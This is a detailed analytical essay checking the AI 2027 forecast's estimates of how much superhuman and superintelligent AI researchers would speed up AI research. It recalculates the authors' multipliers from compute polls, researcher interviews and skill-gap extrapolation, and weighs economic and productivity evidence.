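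Whether half is right depends on how a company's best people contribute. Suppose researchers' contributions add up, their abilities follow a lognormal distribution, and the best of several hundred is 6.25 times as productive as the median. The average researcher is then only about 1.2 times as productive as the median, so making everyone as good as the best would speed up research about 5x. The authors' 2.5x makes more sense if the best researchers already set the direction for everyone else. That seems plausible, since one person with good judgment can decide what a whole team works on, but the authors don't explain how they arrived at half.

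For the next milestone, they use only the part of the survey gap that comes from research taste, 3.25x, because engineering skill matters less once compute is the main constraint. Compute is already the main constraint for a SAR in Method 2, which suggests using 3.25x here too. Taking the square root of 3.25 instead of 6.25 would give 1.8x for this step and reduce the final result from 26x to about 18x. If they had kept their prior guess of 4x, the step would be 2x and the result about 20x.

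#### Diversity and the total

The last correction is for lost diversity, since SARs, like SCs, would mostly be copies of one another. The authors "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by between 0.28 and 0.95, though their table has 0.25 to 0.95. The table's range has a geometric midpoint of 0.49, so the penalty roughly halves the result. This is a much larger penalty than the 0.8 to 1 they applied to the SC, which seems reasonable, since a shared blind spot about what to research is likely to slow progress more than one about code.

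Multiplying 7, 3, 2.5 and 0.49 gives 25.6, which matches the published 26x. The authors' 90% interval is 8x to 139x. Their table gives no range for the 7x. Combining the other three ranges as independent errors gives about 8x to 85x, so the upper end of 139x must come from something else in their spreadsheet, such as a skewed distribution for one of the factors.

The answer about compute can change the total substantially. The following figures were calculated for this text using the authors' formula, without the arithmetic error and with the later steps unchanged.

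| Speed of research with a tenth of the compute | Speedup from 30x faster staff | Method 2 total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (lowest Slack answer) | 2.8x | 10x |
| 0.4 (authors' adjusted figure) | 7.8x | 28x |
| 0.5 (Slack median without the theory answer) | 10.8x | 39x |
| 0.6 (Slack median) | 14.1x | 52x |

With the unadjusted poll result, Method 2 would have given about twice the figure the authors adopted. Their adjustment made the forecast more cautious, so they did not pick the number that gave the fastest takeoff. But it also helped bring Method 2 close to Method 3.

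### Evidence on labour and experiment compute

The compute step depends on how well research labour can replace experiment compute, which economists have since tried to estimate from AI companies' spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, used the standard argument that a company will shift money between chips and salaries until doing so no longer increases progress. At that point, the exponent on each input should equal that input's share of spending. They put compute's share of research spending at 59% to 75%, and used 0.67 as its exponent.

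This is much higher than Method 2's 0.4. At 0.67, a company with a tenth of the compute would make progress at 21% of its current speed, and staff who worked 30 times faster would speed up research only about 3x. Method 2 would then give about 11x, or 15x and 9x at the ends of the range, 0.59 and 0.75. Once Ho and Whitfill allowed for compute in this way, all their estimates of the returns to AI research fell below the level at which AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips.

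Spending shares also have limitations. They describe the effects of small changes to the present mix of chips and staff, not a thirtyfold change. They also assume that companies know what their inputs are worth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if companies don't allocate their money perfectly, the shares still show what they believe about the value of each input. In that sense the shares are another opinion poll, but one that covers the frontier companies themselves, which have spent a great deal of money on the basis of those beliefs.

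#### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how much harder it gets to replace compute with labour as compute becomes scarcer, which a single exponent can't show. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, a company increases its compute per member of staff by σ%. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually limits progress however much labour there is. Method 2 uses a constant exponent, which means σ equals 1.

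Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With K for research compute, H for staff, w for wages and r for the price of compute, their equation is:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over this period, and compute per employee rose faster than the relative price of compute fell. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour is a good substitute for compute.

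They then tried a second model, which counts experiments near the size of a company's largest AI models instead of raw compute. As those AI models grow, each such experiment takes more compute, so a company may need more chips per researcher just to keep doing the same number of useful experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

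For Method 2, the two answers are far apart. Suppose compute has a weight of 0.4, in line with the authors' exponent, and staff become 30 times faster. A σ of 2.58 would then make research about 15 times faster, while a σ of zero would leave its speed unchanged. The 7.8x is in between, so this evidence can't confirm it or rule it out.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to have settled the question. They have just 27 observations, one per company per year. They had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research, and using the wrong ratio wouldn't change σ if the true ratio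 was constant. But if the true ratio changed over the years, both estimates of σ could be wrong. The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the second model, because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data.

Both models also rely on historical spending by companies that hired more people, whereas the first step of Method 2 makes the same people faster, which no company has been able to buy. Speed probably replaces compute better than headcount does, since one fast researcher doesn't have to coordinate with 29 others, but we can't estimate how much better from historical spending.

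#### Whether labour has a ceiling

If labour and compute are complements, labour alone can speed up research only so much, and Method 2 leaves out this limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83, slightly below 1, and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30x.

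The polls allow a similar rough calculation. A curve fitted to Twitter's 1.7x for 10 times the compute and the authors' 0.4x for a tenth of the compute has a σ of about 0.73. On that curve, staff who work 30 times faster speed up research 6.5x, close to the authors' 7x. But 900 times as much labour gives 16x, compared with 21x in Method 2, and unlimited labour gives only 26x. The inputs are too weak for these figures to be reliable. They do suggest that a ceiling affects Method 2's second step more than its first, because by the time the company adds 30 times as many workers, it has already gained much of the speedup that labour can provide.

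Ceilings of this kind may be misleading, because they apply a curve fitted to small changes around the present to very large ones. Imagine a company with a modern supply of chips and a single slow researcher. He could fit the same curve to his own situation and conclude that a billion brilliant colleagues would speed up his research only a few-fold, which is obviously wrong. The SAR also does more than add labour. Its better taste could make each experiment more informative, and the curve leaves that out unless it counts better taste as extra labour.

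*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways AIs might get around a shortage of compute. They could learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments, use better software to reduce the compute each experiment needs, switch to approaches that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments. The paper also cautions that the historical data come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some software improvements may have worked only because of that growth, and progress could be slower with the fixed supply of chips that the takeoff forecast assumes. The researchers who answered the polls were also judging from experience with growing compute.

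How much small experiments can reveal may matter most here, because it determines which of Whitfill and Wu's models is closer to the truth. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tests the hypothesis that the most important algorithmic advances depend on large amounts of compute. It measures how much extra compute a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters would need to do as well without each advance. But an advance can help large models more and still be easy to find at small scale. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, helps large models far more than small ones, yet its inventors discovered it with training runs millions of times smaller than those of 2025's largest models. If most advances are like this, a SAR could do much of its work with little compute. Less dramatic improvements may be harder to spot in small runs, and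 companies keep most of theirs secret.

By autumn 2026, nobody had resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model published in October 2026, leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research.

A direct test would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill suggest a version of this test, as do Cunningham and colleagues. It would be expensive, and only a few companies could run it at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues also propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. This is close to the Slack poll, but it would reach people who allocate frontier compute and ask about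 changes they have seen. The answers could replace the brainstormed 3x and the adjusted 0.4, although anyone using them for a SAR would still have to extrapolate from a doubling to a factor of 30.

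## The 25x from interviews, and whether the estimates agree independently

Method 3, the last way Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the 25x, uses direct estimates of the speedup instead of polls about compute. Forethought's interviewers had asked five researchers how much faster AI would progress if their company had vastly more research labour, and the answers averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert it into software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for researcher quality. This gave 24x for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), close to the 26x from Method 2.

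### What the five researchers answered

Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson held the interviews in March 2024 and published them through Forethought in March 2025. In their scenario, each employee had 30 copies of themselves, which were 30 times as fast but no more skilled.

They first asked about a past project that had taken at least a month, and how long it would have taken in this scenario. Then they asked how soon the company would make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. The appendix to Forethought's report lists each person's answers, which the table converts into speedups.

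| Researcher | One past project | AI progress, shortest period given | AI progress, longer periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x (3 years in 2) | 2x to 2.5x over 10 years, 3x over 30 |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x (5 years in 18 months) | – |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly far more | 20x (60 years in 3) | – |
| 4 | 10x | 10x (3 years in 0.3) | 2.5x to 3.3x over 10 years |
| 5 | – | 3x (3 years in 1) | 5x to 10x over 10 years |

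The highest answer for AI progress is 13 times the lowest. Most of the researchers thought waiting for experiments would be the main constraint, and one said experiments already had to queue for compute. But they differed on what abundant labour could do despite that. One expected it to use up the easy improvements and then run into diminishing returns. Another expected a paradigm shift like the invention of the transformer within three to ten years, and thought extra labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it. Another concern was that the copies would get in each other's way, for instance by having to review each other's code.

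Kokotajlo and Lifland report a range of 1.5x to 20x and a geometric mean of about 5x. They don't show the calculation, but the researchers' answers for the shortest period each considered (1.5, 3.3, 20, 10 and 3) have a geometric mean of about 5.0. Using each person's longest period instead gives 5.2x, so the choice of period hardly affects the average. This is partly luck, because Researcher 4's answer falls to about 3x over ten years while Researcher 5's more than doubles.

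The average is more sensitive to who took part. Without Researcher 3, who answered 20x, it would fall to about 3.5x, and Method 3 would give roughly 17x instead of 24x. Without Researcher 1, it would rise to 6.7x, and Method 3 would give about 33x. There is no reason to exclude either researcher, but a different fifth person could easily have moved the forecast by this much.

All five of Forethought's interviewees had worked at leading AI companies, and a panel that included academics might have given a lower average. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

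### From 5x to 24x

The interviewers asked about overall AI progress, about half of which comes from growing compute. A fivefold overall speedup therefore requires a larger speedup in software, and Kokotajlo and Lifland double the 5x to 10x.

Doubling is a good approximation for large speedups but not for small ones. If compute accounts for half of progress and keeps growing at its usual rate, an overall speedup of m requires a software speedup of 2m − 1. Researcher 1's 1.5x therefore becomes 2x, not 3x. Converting the five answers individually this way gives a log-mean of 8.4x instead of 10x, and Method 3 then gives 21x. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty.

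A larger doubt is whether the researchers were thinking about overall progress. Four of them also estimated the speedup for a single project, which involves little or no growth in compute. Their project estimates have a log-mean of 5.0x, using the midpoints of their ranges and excluding a much larger speedup that Researcher 3 mentioned as possible. The same four researchers' estimates for overall progress average 5.6x.

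Researchers 1 and 4 gave the same number for both questions. If they had counted compute as half of progress, a 5x speedup in research would have given them an overall speedup of only about 3x. They may have estimated only the research speedup and given that as the speedup in AI progress. If so, the doubling is a mistake, and Method 3 should give about 12x.

Another explanation is that a company with 30 times as many workers could run more projects at once, as well as finish each one sooner. Software progress might then speed up more than any single project, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, and the answers were too rough to support much precision. But the doubling is less certain than it seems when treated as a simple conversion of units.

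The last step is the 2.5x for researcher quality, which comes from the survey of eight that Method 2 also uses. Kokotajlo and Lifland give 90% intervals of 1.25x to 20x for the interview average and 1.25x to 5x for the quality step, but they assign no uncertainty to the doubling. Combining the two intervals as independent errors around 24x gives about 5x to 113x, almost exactly the 5x to 112x they published.

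### Compute in the interviews and in the forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the interview scenario "coincidentally quite similar" to their own. They correct for researcher quality and for the difference between overall and software progress, but make no further correction for the scenarios' different treatment of compute.

In the interviews, the company's compute keeps growing at the rate of recent years, while the forecast allows almost no growth. This difference could bias the interview answers in either direction. Growing compute gives AI researchers more chips for experiments, which should help if they are short of chips. But human researchers would benefit from the same growth, and for longer. In Researcher 5's answer, for example, the unaided company gets three years of new chips while it makes three years of progress, and the automated company gets only one year of new chips to make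 the same progress. With compute held fixed, the unaided company would lose more, so the speedup from AI could be larger than 3x.

Some interviewees also said a company with so much labour would use it to get more compute, by earning money or improving chip design. The interviewers told them to assume the same compute with and without the copies. If anyone's estimate included extra compute anyway, it would be too high for a forecast about software alone.

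In the interviews, the copies also get their own compute on top of what the company has, but in the forecast, running the SARs takes 5% of the company's compute. This difference probably matters little. With Method 2's exponent of 0.4, losing 5% of experiment compute would slow research by about 2%. If experiments use only a quarter of the company's compute and the whole 5% comes out of that quarter, experiments lose a fifth of their compute and research slows by about 9%.

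Kokotajlo and Lifland also say that the interviewers prompted respondents to consider that AIs don't need sleep, so Method 3 needs no correction for it. The published script contains no such prompt, but at least some of the researchers seem to have considered it, since the report mentions the benefits of copies that work without breaks.

### Do Methods 2 and 3 really agree?

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25x partly because Methods 2 and 3 "surprisingly converged to a similar answer". This agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the two methods share some evidence and the closeness of their results depends on a correction applied to only one of them.

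Both methods multiply by the same 2.5x for researcher quality, so their agreement can't show whether 2.5x is right. An error in that number would change both results by the same proportion.

Only Method 2 includes the penalty for lost diversity, which roughly halves its result. The penalty should also apply to Method 3, because Forethought's scenario has 30 copies of each employee, which preserves the variety of the staff, whereas SARs are mostly copies of one another. This would lower Method 3's result from 24x to about 12x.

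Leaving the penalty out of both methods would also be consistent. The definition of a SAR already requires enough diversity of expertise to match other top researchers with different skills, although copies could still share blind spots. Without the penalty, Method 2 would give about 52x and Method 3 would stay at 24x. Either way, Method 2's answer is a little more than twice Method 3's.

That difference comes from the earlier steps. Before any correction for quality or diversity, both methods estimate the speedup in software progress if a company had 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast. Method 2 gives 21x and Method 3 gives 10x.

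Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) lists these two figures side by side, and notes that the 21x is for exactly the scenario in the interviews. (It describes the 21x as based on researchers expecting 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute. That was the unadjusted poll result, whereas the 21x assumes progress at 40% of the usual speed.)

It also makes an estimate from a simple economic model, which gives research labour an exponent of 0.5. Making everyone 30 times faster therefore speeds up progress by the square root of 30, about 5.5x. Having 30 times as many workers in parallel gives a smaller speedup, about 2.8x, because they duplicate or obstruct each other's work. Multiplying the two gives about 15x.

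The table applies Kokotajlo and Lifland's later corrections to all three estimates. Except for the 24x and 26x, which they published, the figures in the last two columns were calculated for this text.

| Estimate for 30 times as many workers at 30x speed | Software speedup | With 2.5x for quality | With quality and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, doubled (Method 3) | 10x | 24x | 12x |
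| Forethought's economic model | 15x | 38x | 18x |
| Compute polls and brainstorming (Method 2) | 21x | 52x | 26x |

The published results, 24x in the top row and 26x in the bottom row, come from different columns. The geometric mean of Methods 2 and 3 is about 36x without the diversity penalty and 18x with it. The 25x is the geometric mean of those two figures, so it is a defensible compromise for someone unsure whether the penalty should apply. But Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a different argument for it.

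The near-agreement also depends on using Kokotajlo's 7x for the effect of faster staff. With the 10x that Lifland preferred, Method 2 would give about 37x even after the diversity penalty, compared with Method 3's 24x.

Lifland may also have known the interview results while working on Method 2, since Forethought's report thanks him for feedback. He and Kokotajlo chose several of Method 2's inputs by judgment, and such guesses are hard to make independently of a known answer. This doesn't mean that they adjusted one method to match the other, and they describe the agreement as a surprise.

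#### How much agreement is left

The 90% intervals are 8x to 139x for Method 2 and 5x to 112x for Method 3. They overlap almost completely, but intervals this wide would often overlap this much even if the estimates differed substantially.

If the authors' ranges for the steps that differ between the methods are treated as independent errors, a rough calculation gives two estimates only about a 6% chance of coming within 8% of each other, as 24x and 26x do. Kokotajlo and Lifland were right to be surprised. But the chance of coming within a factor of 2.1, as 10x and 21x do in the consistent comparison, is roughly 50%. That is about as much agreement as one would expect from two very uncertain estimates of the same thing.

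The agreement between Methods 2 and 3 is still some evidence, because they use different questions. In Method 2, people say what they could do with less compute, while in Method 3 they imagine the automated company directly. Someone who thinks that abundant labour would speed up software research by only 2x, or by 200x, has to explain why both questions led to estimates so different from theirs. Together, the methods suggest a multiplier in the tens for a SAR, provided that the shared 2.5x is about right, but they can't distinguish 12x from 50x.

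Forethought's later work doesn't add much independent support. In the same 2025 paper, it uses a range of 2x to 32x for the initial speedup, with a median of 8x, and says it is erring on the conservative side. Multiplying the median by 2.5 would give 20x for a SAR, or about 10x with the diversity penalty. But Forethought measures the speedup against the pace of 2020 to 2024 and worries that earlier AI systems will already have found the easy improvements. The forecast accounts for those separately, in its human-only times, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable.

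Forethought's list of evidence also takes two estimates from the five interviews and three from AI 2027 itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, give a range of 2x to 20x and call such estimates "very speculative". The interview summary, which Davidson co-wrote, gives the same range, so theirs probably isn't new evidence either.

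In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a commenter worried that readers would mistake the formality of such estimates for evidence. The worry seems justified here, because someone who saw a speedup of roughly 10x in several publications could easily think that several groups had found it, when much of the support comes from the same five conversations.

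### Why the separate factors multiply to 14x

The interviewers first asked about AI progress as a whole, then about four ways of getting more out of limited compute: avoiding bugs, designing better experiments, running smaller ones, and prioritizing resources better. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the answers about these four to get 14x, compared with 5x from the direct answers.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better prioritization | Factors multiplied | Direct answer |
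|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x | 1.9x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 1.5x to 2x | less than no bugs | more than no bugs | about the same as no bugs | – | 3.3x |
| 3 | 2x to 5x | 2x to 4x | 10x | 10x to 100x | 400x to 20,000x | 20x |
| 4 | 2x to 5x | 2x to 5x | "massively speeds things up" | little effect | at least 4x to 25x | 10x |
| 5 | 1.05x | 1.1x to 1.15x | 1.15x to 1.2x | 1.05x | 1.4x to 1.5x | 3x |

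Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the factors "typically" multiply to much more than the direct answers. That fits Researcher 3 best. For Researcher 1 the difference is small, and for Researcher 5 the factors multiply to only half the direct answer.

They don't explain how they turned the verbal answers into numbers. One way to reach 14x is to use the midpoint of each range, ignore Researcher 4's verbal answers, and give Researcher 2 a total of about 7x, based on 1.3x for better design and 1.75x for each other factor. Researcher 3's factors then multiply to about 2,800x, or 140 times the direct answer. Without Researcher 3, the multiplied answers average 3.7x and the direct ones 3.5x, so nearly all of the gap comes from Researcher 3.

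This reconstruction may understate the gap among the other four. It treats "massively speeds things up" as no speedup and leaves out four further 2x gains that Researcher 2 mentioned, including improvements to model architecture and data curation. Counting those 2x gains would raise the average for these four researchers to about 7.4x, roughly twice their direct answer.

The two sets of answers also measure different things. Most of the factor estimates cover only the experimental parts of a project, so a 2x speedup from avoiding bugs needn't make the whole project twice as fast, and the product of the factors overstates the total speedup. But the four factors also leave out much of what the copies would do, such as writing code and analysing results 30 times faster. This omission makes the product too low, and may be why Researcher 5's direct answer was larger.

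If the direct 5x corresponds to a 10x speedup in software, as Method 3 assumes, it is fairer to compare the 14x with 10x. Forethought instead doubles the 14x as well, to 28x. This seems hard to justify, because the 14x comes from estimates of how fast a project's experiments would finish.

The interviews are therefore weaker evidence against multiplying factors than they seem from the headline numbers, but they do show how easily one wide guess can dominate a product. Researcher 3 thought that better prioritization might speed up an entire project by 10x to 100x, so the choice of which end to use changes the product tenfold. The upper end is also five times the same researcher's estimate for everything combined. At least one of those answers must be badly off. It could be the combined estimate, since people may choose a moderate total just because a very high one sounds implausible.

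Kokotajlo and Lifland use the direct answers for the SAR. If they had used the 14x and kept their other steps, Method 3 would have given 70x, or 35x without the doubling. Dividing the 5.8x for the superhuman coder (SC) by the ratio of 14 to 5 would lower it to about 2.1x, but this would mostly correct for guesses Researcher 3 made about a different scenario. No single factor in the SC's calculation is above 3x, so one extreme guess can't dominate the result in the same way. The factors can still overlap, and the interviews can't be used to measure by how much.

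## The 250x and 2,000x: extrapolating from differences between human researchers

The 25x multiplier is for AIs that match the best human researcher. Surveys help less beyond that point because nobody has worked with a researcher far better than the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate. They take the difference between a company's median researcher and its best, as judged by the eight people they surveyed, and assume that each further step of that size would speed up research by the same factor. This gives 250x for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and, with some rougher adjustments, 2,000x for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

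### How the authors calculate the two numbers

AI 2027 starts from the survey's 3.25x for the gap between human researchers in research taste alone, rather than the 6.25x for all skills. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two such gaps above the best human, and the effects of the gaps multiply to give 10.6x, which AI 2027 rounds to 10x. Multiplying the 25x for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by 10 gives 250x.

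Using the full gap of 6.25x would have given 6.25² × 25 = 977x, almost four times the 250x. The authors give the full gap as 6.5x when they derive the 250x, but as 6.25x elsewhere. With 6.5x, the result would be 1,056x.

Counting taste alone is more cautious, but it may leave out compute savings from better engineering. In their estimates for the two earlier milestones, the authors expect good engineering to save a lot of compute through smaller experiments and fewer bugs. A SIAR would presumably find savings that the best human engineers miss. Someone who accepts the rest of the method could therefore defend any figure between 250x and about 1,000x.

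#### From 250x to 2,000x

ASI must also be two gaps above the best human, but these gaps are measured across the whole field rather than within one AI company. The authors think the median machine learning professional is roughly as far below an AI company's median researcher as that researcher is below the company's best. This makes the field-wide gap nearly twice the company gap, so ASI is nearly four company gaps above the best human. A SIAR is already two company gaps above, so the remaining distance is a bit less than another jump from SAR to SIAR. The authors add half a jump for extending the AI's abilities from AI research to every other cognitive task, for a total of about 1.25 jumps.

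If each jump multiplies research speed by 10, then 1.25 jumps multiply it by 17.8, which would raise the multiplier from 250x to about 4,400x for ASI. The authors reduce the 17.8x to 8x, which gives 2,000x.

They make this reduction because they expect r to fall. In their model, r is the number of times the value of AI labour doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. It should fall as the easier discoveries run out. But r describes how hard it is to build a better AI, while the multiplier measures how much that AI speeds up research once it exists. A falling r is a good reason to lengthen the human-only time, which the authors do separately by using 1.5 jumps instead of 1.25, but not to lower the multiplier as well. (When explaining the 1.5 jumps, they write that they expect r to be "increasing", which must be a slip, because an increasing r would make the jumps easier.)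 A better reason to lower the multiplier would be that improvements in taste eventually do less for research, but the authors don't give that argument here.

The half jump for other tasks also looks odd, since an AI doesn't get better at AI research by learning law or medicine. Without it, the remaining three quarters of a jump would give 5.6x and a total of about 1,400x. The authors could reply that mastering every field takes more general ability, which would help with AI research too.

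Another of their guesses allows a rough check of the 2,000x figure. They think the median researcher at a frontier company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. ASI is two field-wide gaps above the best human, so the check multiplies the SIAR's 250x by this ratio twice. A ratio of 3 gives 2,250x, close to the published figure, and a ratio of 10 gives 25,000x.

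#### The effect of errors in the gap

Applying the gap more than once compounds any error in it. The table keeps the SAR's multiplier at 25 and changes only the median-to-best gap. Only the 3.25x and 6.25x come from the authors. The other figures are calculated without rounding 10.6 to 10.

| Median-to-best gap | SIAR multiplier | ASI multiplier before the authors' reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 100x | 570x |
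| 2.5x | 156x | 1,500x |
| 3.25x (taste only) | 264x | 5,000x |
| 4x | 400x | 12,800x |
| 6.25x (all skills) | 977x | 95,000x |

The ASI multiplier depends on the gap raised to the power of 4.5, so a 20% error in the gap changes the multiplier by a factor of 2.3. A survey of eight people can't measure the gap that precisely. The 2,000x is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of 10, even if the method is right.

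The method also depends on four assumptions about research. Apparent differences in taste must reflect real differences in ability. Skill must be distributed so that the gap between the median and best researchers is a sensible unit, which is why the authors assume a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of skill follows a bell curve). Each further step above the best human must help by the same proportion as the steps below. Finally, greater skill must speed up research when the supply of chips stays the same.

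### What researchers' output shows about their ability

For decades, studies of human performance have found large differences between people, some much larger than 3.25x. But most of these studies measure output, which also depends on things that an AI wouldn't inherit from a talented person.

William Shockley's *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) counted the papers and patents of staff at several large American laboratories and found that output was roughly lognormal, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for research skill. Shockley argued that this was because publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. If output is the product of eight such factors, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each will publish about 25 times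 as much.

This makes the authors' extrapolation look easier. With eight factors, a researcher needs to be only 16% better than the median at each to be 3.25 times as productive. An AI would need to be 34% better than the best human at each factor to be a SIAR, which doesn't sound impossible.

But under the same explanation, the pattern could break down above the human range. Some of the factors are probabilities, such as the chance of recognising a worthwhile result, and a probability can't exceed 100%. Suppose that all eight were probabilities and the best researcher succeeded 80% of the time at each. An AI that never failed would be only about 6 times as productive, less than a SIAR's 10x. Output among people could still look lognormal, because most people would be too far below the limit for it to noticeably affect the distribution.

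#### Programmers and star performers

Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, gave the same tasks to twelve experienced programmers. The slowest took up to 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. This result helped popularise the idea that some programmers are ten times as productive as others, but it compares the fastest with the slowest. If the times were lognormal and the median was midway between the extremes on a log scale, the fastest programmer would have been about 5 times as fast as the median.

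Even that is probably too high, because some programmers debugged at a terminal while others submitted their programs and waited for the results, and they didn't all use the same programming language. Lutz Prechelt's *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (1999) argued that the famous ratio was wrong for reasons like these. The original study is also about coding, which the authors leave out when they choose 3.25x over 6.25x.

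*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) used much more data, covering the output of more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In nearly all of its samples, a power law fitted better than a bell curve. A power law has an even heavier tail than a lognormal distribution, with more people at extreme levels of output.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the way O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance made heavy tails likely. For researchers, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted papers in leading journals. Most researchers rarely publish in those journals, so the counts will be very uneven even if the researchers' abilities are not. Aguinis later moved away from the pure power law. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared several distributions across 229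 samples and found that distributions with exponential tails best fit about three quarters of them. Those tails thin out faster than the tails of a power law or a lognormal distribution.

The studies all show that the best performers often produce several times as much as the median, so 3.25x is not surprising for a group of researchers. The studies don't establish that ability is lognormal, or that it varies as much as output.

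#### Luck, resources and credit

Successful scientists attract funding, assistants and attention, which help them succeed again. The sociologist Robert Merton called part of this the Matthew effect in 1968, when he described how famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company with a reputation for good taste gets more compute, runs more experiments and has more successes, which adds to the reputation.

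Luck has a similar effect. Research involves many risky bets, and whoever looks best after a few years has probably been lucky as well as skilled. If luck and resources explain half the variation in researchers' apparent taste, on a logarithmic scale, someone who looks 3.25 times as good as the median is on average only 1.8 times as good. Applying the smaller gap twice gives 3.25x instead of 10.6x, which lowers the SIAR's multiplier from 250 to about 81.

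The figure of one half is only an illustration, and the survey respondents may have allowed for luck, since they knew their colleagues and could judge their reasoning as well as their results. The real gap could also be larger than it appears, because colleagues share ideas. A median researcher at a frontier company works on problems that better researchers chose, and benefits from their advice. A company made up entirely of median researchers would lack that help.

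Judging research ideas is hard even for experienced researchers. Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research. The task is to pick the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the worst did no better than chance. If researchers often disagree about which proposal is better, they probably also disagree about whose taste is best. A benchmark like this couldn't identify superhuman taste, because it would mark an AI wrong when it correctly disagreed with the researchers.

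The essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that real differences in ability can have enormous effects. According to the essay, Einstein made key discoveries much faster than all other theoretical physicists combined because he was somewhat smarter than them in certain ways. If a small advantage is enough to solve problems that nobody else can, an AI slightly better than the best researcher might be far more productive.

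General relativity is a strong example, since it is hard to say how long physics would have taken to develop it without Einstein. Special relativity is a weaker one, because Lorentz and Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics by 1905. Einstein gets most of the credit, but without him the theory would probably have arrived within a few years. The multiplier measures how much time a scientist saved everyone else, and reputation is a poor guide to that.

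### The authors' case for headroom

Research taste may still improve far beyond that of the best human, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think it does. They estimate that AIs at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at choosing experiments, without counting any improvement in carrying them out. The 2,000x requires only 80x beyond a SAR, which is well within this limit.

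AI 2027 starts with observable differences between people. The average person couldn't do AI research at all. The median researcher at a frontier company is probably several times better than the median AI researcher, and the best researcher at the company is about three times better again. Each more select group is much better than the one before, and AI 2027 sees no sign of the improvement levelling off. AI companies appear to agree, since they pay their top researchers extremely well.

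The best researcher alive is also unlikely to be at the limit of what is possible, because only a small number of people have ever tried to do AI research. Across a thousand or a million Earths, somebody would presumably be better than anyone on ours, and the authors guess that this person might have about 10 times the research taste of today's best researcher.

All of those people would still have human brains. AI developers can change an AI's size, learning algorithm and basic architecture, or combine several designs, and many SIARs working together could search these options much faster than people can. The authors think that architectures much more efficient than neural networks probably exist, as do learning algorithms much better than the brain's. On this view, humans cover a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and there is no reason to expect the best design to be close to that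 part.

To estimate roughly how far the range extends, they use Lindy's law, usually stated as a rule of thumb that something's expected remaining life is proportional to its age. The Great Pyramid, for example, has lasted for millennia and will probably last for millennia more. Similarly, they suggest, the best research speed that humans could achieve may be about as far above today's top geniuses as those geniuses are above their more ordinary peers.

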